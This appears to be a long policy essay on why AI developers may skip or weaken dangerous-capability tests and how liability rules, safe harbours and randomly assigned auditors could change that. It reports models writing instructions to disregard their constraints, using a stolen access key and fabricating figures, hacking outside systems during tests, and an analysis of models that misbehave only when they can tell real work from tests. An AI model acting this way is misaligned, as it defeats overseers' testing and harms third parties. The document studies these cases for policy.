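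xAI is a more specific case because it does have a framework. The index found no data from xAI on whether its models could speed up AI research, and no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. A bad result therefore has few formal consequences, which weakens fear of those consequences as an explanation for the missing tests. The company also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. Answering 35 questions is cheap, but the survey asks a company to share what it knows rather than to learn anything new, so xAI's silence is better evidence of secrecy than of avoidance.

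The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. An F for risk assessment means that outsiders have little reason to trust a company's testing, though the company may still have done some.

### How much warning do weak and late tests lose?

A weak test that misses a danger in one AI model may catch it in the next, when the danger has grown. Weak testing then delays detection, and *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long the delay could be.

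They measure danger on a scale from 0 to 10, put the threshold at 5 and let AI models become more dangerous by one unit in each step of time. A detection rate, r, describes how good the tests are at each level of danger. If r is the same at every level, the chance that the tests have still not noticed the crossing when danger is d units past the threshold is

e^(−rd).

Bova and colleagues' numbers correspond to a rate of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. One step after the crossing, strong tests have missed it 14% of the time and weak tests 61%. They then lower the rate to 0.1 for all dangers above level 6, as if the testers had run out of money for harder tests.

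| | Average delay, if the tests ever notice | Chance that they never notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tests at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost none |
| Weak tests at every level | 1.5 steps | 8% |
| Strong tests up to level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | 9% |
| Weak tests up to level 6 | 1.3 steps | 41% |

If a step took four months, strong tests at every level would detect the crossing about two months late, and weak tests about six months late. Weak tests that stop improving soon after the threshold are much worse, because they miss the crossing entirely about 40% of the time. Their average delay looks slightly shorter only because it excludes the crossings they miss.

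Late tests can also delay the warning. If the rate is 0.1 until danger reaches level 6 and rises only then, the average delay grows by about one step, and the chance of any warning in the first step after the crossing is only about 10%, however good the later tests are. Setting the threshold at a level the tests barely cover is even worse, because the chance of missing the crossing then rises above 80%, even if the tests for lesser dangers are excellent. A developer could therefore appear to test thoroughly by running many good tests below the threshold and few above it.

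Bova and colleagues warn that some of their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For example, they assume that tests never raise a false alarm and fail independently of one another. Real tests can all fail for the same reason, such as the model refusing every dangerous request, so the true delays could be longer.

The calculated delay is the same whether the tests are weak because of fear, haste or thrift. But Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as a separate obstacle, because it can keep a company from acting even when a good test gives a timely warning. With a deadline near, people may dismiss the warning as a false alarm and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

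### Models in use before any release test

Most safety frameworks were designed around testing before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, unlike a product such as a car, which mainly endangers people after it is sold. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could sabotage research. A test in the week before launch comes too late to prevent any of these. METR recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities at least before they let many employees use a model.

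Developers had not fully adopted this advice by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before models are used broadly inside the company, rather than after. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing." He added that published tests may not represent how developers actually use the models.

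This gap is where a bad result would be particularly inconvenient. Developers use their newest models for research, so a finding that restricts internal use slows down the next model as well as the current one. But there are innocent explanations. The frameworks date from a time when the main worry was what the public would do with a model. A model also keeps changing during training, so test results from March may not apply to the version that employees use in May. Developers would need to repeat the tests, which takes time and money.

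Some of the best evidence against avoidance also comes from inside the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models, all in training runs or unreleased research models. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one model inserted unauthorised instructions into the summaries it writes to keep track of a long task, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. Another model, while answering questions about company earnings, found someone else's access key on the internet, used it without permission, and made up the figures when it still couldn't find them.

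People outside OpenAI could not easily have discovered these cases. The company searched its own records, investigated what it found and chose to publish it. Alongside the findings, it stated that the industry had not solved alignment well enough to keep developing at full speed for much longer. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would not have assigned people to read summaries from training runs.

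OpenAI's record on disclosure is less impressive. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, outside researchers had revealed about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Embarrassment may therefore have partly motivated the September disclosures. But in the wiki case OpenAI failed to tell the public, which is a different fault from refusing to look.

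### When is it reasonable to decline a test?

A test has no value for a decision that will be the same whatever the result. If a developer has already classified a model as dangerous and given it the full safeguards, another test of the same threshold would waste effort. OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied safeguards this way as a precaution.

The excuse works only if the safeguards are in place and nobody else needs the test results. Software companies, for instance, may want to know how good a model is at finding flaws in their products, even if its developer has already restricted it. Bova and colleagues also found that testing only around one threshold leaves people unprepared for what comes next. A developer that stops measuring once a model reaches High could easily miss the model's approach to Critical.

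In 2025, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results changed companies' decisions much. If he was right, skipping a test did little harm at the time because the results would have had little effect anyway. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to slow Astra and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that results now influence decisions more.

Some tests also create or spread hazardous knowledge. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Anyone who stole the finished test would have a collection of working attacks. Publishing a detailed biological test could likewise help would-be attackers.

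This is usually a reason to change the test or restrict who sees its results, rather than to do without the information. Developers already ask models about related laboratory skills instead of having them make a pathogen. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies share sensitive methods and results with government institutes when they can't publish them.

A test can also harm people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test in July 2026, and Gioino reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies in its own tests. A developer that can't contain a model has a good reason to postpone the most realistic hacking tests, but an equally good reason not to give the model other work with the same access. When Canal raised his concern about buying flaws, one leading AI company replied that its model could search the open internet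 for new ones, which would have saved money but shifted the danger to strangers.

The hardest objection is that more tests may reveal nothing about a model that recognises them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. Its developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it plants no security flaws in any of them. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

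Suppose first that a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of its tasks, whatever the circumstances. The tests would almost certainly expose it. If the assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant would do better by choosing how often to misbehave. If it can't tell tests from real work, and gains nothing by behaving well after release, its best plan is to plant a flaw in about one task in 1,000. This gives it a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in customers' code. The tests still help, because they catch the assistant most of the time and force it to misbehave rarely.

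Now suppose real work often contains some clue that never appears in a test. The assistant can behave perfectly until it sees such a clue and only then plant a flaw. It passes 1,000 tests as easily as ten, so the developer learns nothing by running more tests.

A developer could fairly cite this result when it declines to repeat a test that its model can recognise. But the argument supports making tests more realistic, not putting less effort into testing. It also doesn't excuse skipping dangerous capability evaluations because, as Kovařík and colleagues note, a successful attack still proves that the model has the ability. A developer that relies on this objection should be able to point to its work on better tests. Otherwise, the objection looks more like an excuse.

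### Which forms of avoidance does the evidence support?

Published sources show many gaps in testing but contain very little direct evidence of why the gaps exist. The frankest statements about motive concern emissions, which developers can estimate from their own records. No comparable statement about weapons or hacking is known. The verdicts below therefore separate whether each gap exists from whether avoidance explains it.

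| Form | Does it happen? | Is avoidance the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Plausible at developers that publish almost nothing, though they may test in private | Unsupported: the developers with the most to lose under their own rules publish the most tests |
| Weak test | Shown in 2024 and 2025 | Plausible, particularly in Anthropic's change from ten attempts to one |
| Narrow scope | Shown in published results, such as the missing tests without safeguards | Plausible for Google and Meta, but Anthropic's choice went the other way |
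| Test run too late | Shown for models in use inside the companies | Plausible, though haste and old habits explain it about as well |
| Result left uninterpreted | Shown in the 2025 reports | Plausible, because an explanation would have cost little |
| Result not passed upward | Unsupported: the Astra and GPT-6.1 results led to decisions by the company | Unsupported |

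## How can liability and default rules make testing worth a developer's while?

Laws can give developers a reason to test their models without prescribing the tests. For example, they can make developers who skip testing pay more when their models cause harm, treat untested models as dangerous, or reduce penalties for companies that look for problems and report them. Courts already punish some deliberate ignorance, but their rules work best when a company nearly knows the answer.

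### What the law already does about chosen ignorance

The doctrine of willful blindness treats a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Hong Kong company Pentalpha copied a deep fryer that the French company SEB sold outside the United States, so it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha later argued that it hadn't known of one.

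The Court ruled against Pentalpha and held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. A lower court had required only indifference to a known risk, which the Supreme Court found too loose. The Congressional Research Service, in *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, thought the Court's definition could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

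An AI developer could easily fall outside the doctrine. The 20% chance that a model is dangerous, which justified a test in the earlier example, isn't a high probability. A developer that never commissions a test may also have taken no deliberate action to avoid the result. The doctrine fits better if a pilot study alarms the testers and a manager then cancels the full study. A developer that also skips the pilot faces less legal risk.

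A company can be negligent if it should have known of a danger, whatever it believed. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about an insulation worker with asbestos disease, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their products and must test them, doing research "commensurate with the dangers involved".

That standard is hard to apply when nobody has measured the dangers. Victims usually also have to prove that a proper test would have prevented their injury. If a criminal used an untested model to attack a power station, the victims would have to show what the missing test would have found, and that the developer would then have withheld the model or added safeguards that stopped the attack. Many American courts also refuse to treat a failure to test as a separate claim.

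Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about the problem of proof. Courts have relaxed what injured people must prove in tort suits before. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, courts often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that when an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Courts could reason the same way about a missing safety test, but few have yet had the chance.

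### When test results become evidence

As with chemicals, a developer's own tests can supply the evidence its victims need. Ramakrishnan adds that the tests can show that the developer knew of the risk. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a court awards to punish the defendant rather than to compensate the victim.

Test records can also help a developer defend itself in court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that GPT-4o had passed, an argument that a developer with no tests could not make.

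*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' legal exposure. But regulators in nuclear energy and aviation demand extensive records, so a company without them would be in trouble with regulators even if no one sued it. AI developers have had more freedom to decide what to record.

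A record of a worrying test result is good evidence of care if the developer then added safeguards, but it may be the most damaging document in the case if the developer released the model unchanged. Fear of lawsuits should therefore discourage testing most at developers that don't expect to act on what they find. It may still discourage testing at careful ones, because a jury that knows about a disaster can read a clear warning into an ambiguous score.

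van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, or declare that doing so is evidence of care. They also suggest replacing negligence with strict liability for some kinds of risk.

### Should developers pay however careful they were?

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) favours strict liability, arguing that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. Weil expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the model at all. A strictly liable developer would have to consider that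 question, because it would pay for the harm even if it had followed those practices. Strict liability also wouldn't require lawmakers to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, follows this approach. It would make a developer strictly liable if its model caused a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill would cover only developers of very large general-purpose models, and they could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat these models as products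 and their developers as manufacturers.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the case for strict liability, argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. The bill would remove the need to prove it. The bill doesn't require developers to test or to carry insurance, so it depends on their wanting to find a danger before they have to pay for the harm it causes. In the earlier example, a developer would want to find the danger if it expected to pay for more than a sixth of the harm.

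Victims would still have to prove that a particular model caused their injury, and Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives a developer even more to lose from evidence of this. He compares a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers, which can keep logs, with one whose weights anyone can download. After a cyberattack, victims would find it much harder to show that the attacker had used the downloadable model. The riskier release could therefore expose the developer to less liability. A negligence rule has the same problem, but it at least lets a court find the developer negligent for choosing that release.

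Ramakrishnan would keep negligence liability and strengthen it. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Having no test results on file would then protect the developer less. This would probably help more with misaligned behaviour than with misuse, since a model that gives a criminal what he asks for has not clearly malfunctioned.

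He also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it may help defenders more. The developer would pay for the damage from attacks, while other people got most of the protection.

Much of the dispute with Weil is about what courts will do. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can already find a company negligent for releasing a product whose risks it can't control. He found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted its model's dangerous behaviour. But so few of these cases have reached judgment that Weil's narrower forecast could still prove right.

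Neither rule removes the incentive to stay ignorant. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate. In the worked example, a developer that expects to pay for 10% of the harm makes 94 without testing and 90 with a good test. If failing to test doubled its damages, it would make 88 without testing, and so would test. But if a weak test that catches half of dangerous models also counted as investigating, the developer would make 91 by using it instead.

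### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

A company can't lose more than it has, which limits the threat of having to pay for a catastrophe. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer has assets of $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The table uses his figures to work out the expected costs of three safety programmes, in millions of dollars.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to a strictly liable developer | Cost to society |
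|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because a careful developer can escape liability. With these numbers, negligence does work better as long as courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer then pays only the 50 for that programme, which is less than the 60 it expects to lose with the basic one. If courts insist on the comprehensive programme, the developer has to spend 200 to escape liability. It does better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, so the stricter standard leaves society worse off.

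The objection is weaker for smaller catastrophes. The largest developers could survive a $1 billion claim, so the Future of Life Institute's bill could affect their behaviour at damages well below the most they can pay. For larger risks, Weil has proposed punitive damages after accidents that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money.

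Insurance could raise the limit on the damages a developer can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that covering the most extreme AI risks will need special institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government support. Developers in a mutual would share one another's losses, so they would have a reason to care how well their rivals tested. But the insurance would have to reward developers for testing, since a policy that only raises premiums when tests find dangerous capabilities can give developers a reason not to test.

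Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he had concluded that governments must also require developers to investigate risks in advance, partly because highly dangerous abilities were now emerging.

### Shields for developers that meet a standard

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a state senate bill, would shield a developer from liability for catastrophes it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer published and followed a safety protocol and published a summary of its test results. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill. The senate sent it back to a committee in May 2026, according to the legislature's page for *SB3444*.

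The bill sets no minimum standard for the tests, and its exceptions could reward ignorance. The Supreme Court explained in *Global-Tech* that a reckless person knows of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway. A developer that found such a risk and released its model could therefore lose the shield, while one that ran a poor test and found nothing could keep it. A developer also wouldn't have to publish anything if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" from a model it had already evaluated. That claim is easier to make when nobody has examined the new model closely, though a court might find it unreasonable.

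Other proposals rely on outside standards. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have shielded developers who complied with third-party standards. The bill did not pass that year, but Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its supporters planned a revised version in which independent organisations would certify companies.

A liability shield can do harm if the standard for earning it is too low. In the worked example, a developer that expects to pay for 25% of the harm makes 85 without testing, 86.5 with the weak test and 90 with the good one, so it chooses the good test. If the weak test earned it a complete shield, it would make 94 with that test and would switch to it, and society's total would fall from 90 to 64. A standard that is good at first can also become outdated. Van der Merwe and his coauthors warn that shields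 could keep safety practices from improving, because companies would have little reason to exceed the requirements.

### Treating an untested model as dangerous

A government or company can also reverse the burden of proof. The developer then has to add safeguards unless a test shows that the model doesn't need them, rather than only after a test shows that the model is dangerous. Drug approval works in a similar way.

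Requiring full safeguards on untested models gives a developer a reason to test even if nobody can sue it. In the worked example, a developer that pays for none of the harm makes 100 by releasing its model untested without this rule. Under the rule, it makes 60 if it doesn't test, while a good test leaves it with 90. It would now pay up to 32 for a test that it would previously have refused even if it were free.

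Such a default can be wasteful when the danger is unlikely and no good test exists. If the chance of danger were 5%, the expected harm from an untested model would be 15, less than the 40 that safeguards cost. A sensible rule would therefore start with a cheap screen and apply the default only to models that might plausibly be dangerous.

The more serious weakness is that the developer wants permission to leave out the safeguards and can get it with a bad test as well as with a good one. The table shows the results under the reversed burden when the developer pays for none of the harm and every test costs 2.

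| What the developer does | Value to the developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Adds safeguards without testing | 60 | 60 |
| Uses a test that catches every danger | 90 | 90 |
| Uses a test that catches half of dangers | 94 | 64 |
| Uses a test that catches nothing | 98 | 38 |

The developer makes more money when the test is worse. If the test catches fewer than about 42% of dangers, society would do better to skip it and add the safeguards to every model.

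Europe's chemicals law has had this problem. Since 2007, companies have had to supply safety data before they can sell most chemicals in large amounts, a principle known as "no data, no market". But when German authorities checked the files for high-volume chemicals, they found that companies had been able to register many of these chemicals without all the required information.

Liability and a reversed burden can work better together than separately. Suppose the developer expects to pay for 15% of the harm. With liability alone, it makes 91 by releasing its model untested and 90 with a good test, so it doesn't test. With the reversed burden alone, it would choose the worst test the rules allowed. With both, it makes 90 with the good test, 89.5 with a test that catches half of dangers and 89 with a useless one. The reversed burden rules out skipping the test, and even this modest liability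 makes the good test the best choice. If a good test cost much more than a bad one, the developer would have to expect to pay for a larger share of the harm before it chose the good one.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied a reversed burden of proof to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it released the model with the stronger safeguards because it couldn't clearly rule out the possibility, as it had for earlier models.

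One of the tests asked small groups of people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic didn't think this proved the model was over the threshold, but the result was close enough to worry the company. It added automated filters that screened conversations for help with such weapons, and tightened security to make the model harder to steal. It left its less capable model Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, under the ordinary safeguards.

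The filters targeted a narrow set of weapons, so most customers would hardly have noticed them. A precaution that disrupts so little is easier to adopt under uncertainty than one that stops a release.

The decision still depended heavily on Anthropic's judgement. The company chose the tests, as developers usually do, and could also change what the safeguards had to achieve. About a week before the release, it amended its policy so that the stronger security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable given what was practical, but a default protects people less if the company can relax it shortly before it applies.

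### Safe harbours for companies that look

A safe harbour lowers or removes penalties for those who look for problems, report them and fix them. American environmental law provides the best-studied example. A company that audits its own factories for violations may produce evidence that a regulator uses to fine it.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico analysed this problem in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000). A regulator wants a firm to look for violations and correct them, and a single fine can't easily encourage both. A high fine for every violation gives the firm a reason to fix what it finds, but it can also discourage the firm from looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico concluded that the fine should depend on how hard the firm had investigated.

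Suppose a factory has a 20% chance of an unnoticed leak. Looking for the leak costs 2 and repairing it costs 10. If the factory doesn't report a leak, the regulator finds out a quarter of the time and imposes a fine for the pollution so far, even if the factory has since repaired the leak. The table shows the factory's expected costs.

| Fine | Doesn't look | Looks and hides any leak | Looks, reports and repairs |
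|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for every leak | 5 | 7 | 24 |
| 25 for a reported leak, 100 for others | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 0 for a reported leak, 100 for others | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 25 for a reported leak, 200 for others | 10 | 12 | 9 |

If every leak carries the same fine, the factory doesn't look for leaks. A 75% discount for reporting still isn't enough, because the factory would be trading a small chance of a large fine for the certainty of a smaller one. Looking becomes the cheapest choice if reported leaks carry no fine, or if the discount is combined with a higher fine for unreported leaks.

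A regulator usually can't see how hard a firm has looked for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore considered signs the regulator can see, such as whether the firm self-reported a violation, how the regulator discovered it and what the firm did to correct it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has had an audit policy since 1995. If a company discovers a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the agency can waive the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions, the agency can reduce that part by 75%. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

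By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to report possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies mostly disclosed problems, such as failures to file paperwork, that were minor compared with the violations the agency found itself. Companies may have hidden serious violations, not looked for them, had few to report, or dealt with them in other ways.

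Later research was more favourable. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. This fits the invented example, in which a discount works better when the factory has more to fear from staying silent. Short and Toffel found in 2011 that facilities that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. The policy may not explain all of that improvement, because companies that chose to report may already have been more committed to improving.

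### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation uses a safe harbour to learn about near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

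The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares its findings. The FAA also waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and meets certain conditions. The programme has since received more than two million reports.

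Trout and colleagues propose a similar voluntary database for AI incidents, run by the American standards agency NIST. Anonymity would be harder to protect, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers, and a detailed description of an incident could reveal whose model was involved. The aviation system also collects reports of events that somebody has already noticed, so this kind of system can spread a warning but can't make a company run a test.

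An outside reporting channel might help more with test results that never reach a company's executives. An engineer who noticed something alarming in a set of transcripts could report it without first persuading a manager. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would set up a confidential channel for reporting serious AI incidents, open to both developers and the public. LegiScan listed the bill as pending in committee as of its last update in September.

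### Keeping immunity from covering known wrongs

A safe harbour could reward companies for hiding old problems instead of looking for new ones. A company that already knows about a violation could order an audit, pretend the audit uncovered it and claim immunity. It could also keep breaking a rule, knowing that it can confess if an inspector seems likely to visit.

The environmental and aviation programmes both try to prevent this. The Environmental Protection Agency refuses the waiver if the company reported only after an inspection began, if it had recently committed the same violation, or if the violation caused serious harm. It also excludes problems found through monitoring that the law already required. The FAA excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, and pilots it has found in violation within the previous five years. These conditions work because an outsider can check most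 of them against a date or an earlier record.

An AI safe harbour could borrow them. A developer might be protected from punitive damages for a danger it reported within a few weeks of the test, but only if it also added safeguards or held the model back. It should still have to compensate any victims. Without that duty, a developer in the worked example could report a danger, release the model unchanged and save the 40 that the safeguards cost.

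Reporting deadlines also need a starting point that doesn't reward ignorance. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. For a developer that never read its logs, the 72 hours might never begin. Lawmakers could instead start the deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have learned the facts. Negligence law already uses this standard to decide what someone should have known.

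## Who should choose, run and pay for the tests?

Rules that reward a clean test result work badly if the developer can choose an easy test or a lenient tester. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked the factories' pollution auditors.

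From 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories needed an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a licence, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose the licence for a false report. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

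The researchers and the regulator randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

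The engineers also checked some plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29% of readings under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

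Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants accounted for the fall, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the electricity when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed what plants did only where a bad result would bring a severe penalty. An honest test of an AI model would likewise protect few people if its developer could ignore the result.

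Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can choose, and the plant pays a fixed price. Duflo and colleagues had measured the effects over only two years, and they warned that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### What would carry over to AI?

The parts of the Gujarat system support one another, and the experiment could not measure the effect of each one separately. Suppose a tester expects a developer to give it future work worth 10 for reporting a clean result and none for reporting a danger. If a second team rechecks 20% of reports, the tester gains by lying unless the penalty for being caught is more than 50. If a regulator instead assigns the next job at random, the developer has no future work to offer, and a much smaller penalty is enough to deter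 lying.

Random assignment and a central fund would be fairly easy to copy. A regulator could charge each large developer a fee and pay the testers the same amount whatever they found. The main obstacle is the shortage of testers. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, but very few organisations can test whether a leading AI model could help someone build biological weapons. Testers also need time to learn a developer's systems, and for similar reasons Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need random assignments of more than a year.

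Rechecking is harder to copy in AI testing. Two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment should get similar readings. But two teams can get very different scores from the same AI model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities, so different scores don't prove that either team was dishonest. If the second team catches only half of the false reports it checks, the penalty in the example has to rise from 50 to 100 to deter false reports equally well.

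A regulator could get around this by giving testers a model whose faults it already knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only send the model questions, without access to its weights or training data. Four teams are too few to show how much access matters, but regulators could use the same method to grade testers against a known answer. The exercise also suggests that a competent tester with poor access might pass a dangerous model in good faith.

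### Testing by permission

AI developers currently decide which outsiders test their unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, said testers must stay on developers' good side. He told Axios that the short testing windows and limited access are "downstream of this problem". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training rather than just before release. Without a legal right of access, that would make testers depend even more on the developer's goodwill.

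Payment can create a similar dependence. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. An AI tester that refuses developers' money avoids this problem but still needs their permission to test their models.

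Researchers can test released models without an invitation, though they may lose their accounts or face legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators and also favours protection for whistleblowers. A safe harbour would help outsiders find dangers the developer missed, but it wouldn't give them access to models the company hasn't released.

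Government institutes don't depend on developers for income. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have both tested models before release and found problems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. The company fixed them within one working day. But Britain has no law that makes developers cooperate with its institute, and the American one also relies on voluntary agreements.

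### The American institute

The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department and has changed its name twice. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

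President Trump then signed an executive order in June that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A developer can still refuse without breaking any rule. An earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the cut a victory for the industry.

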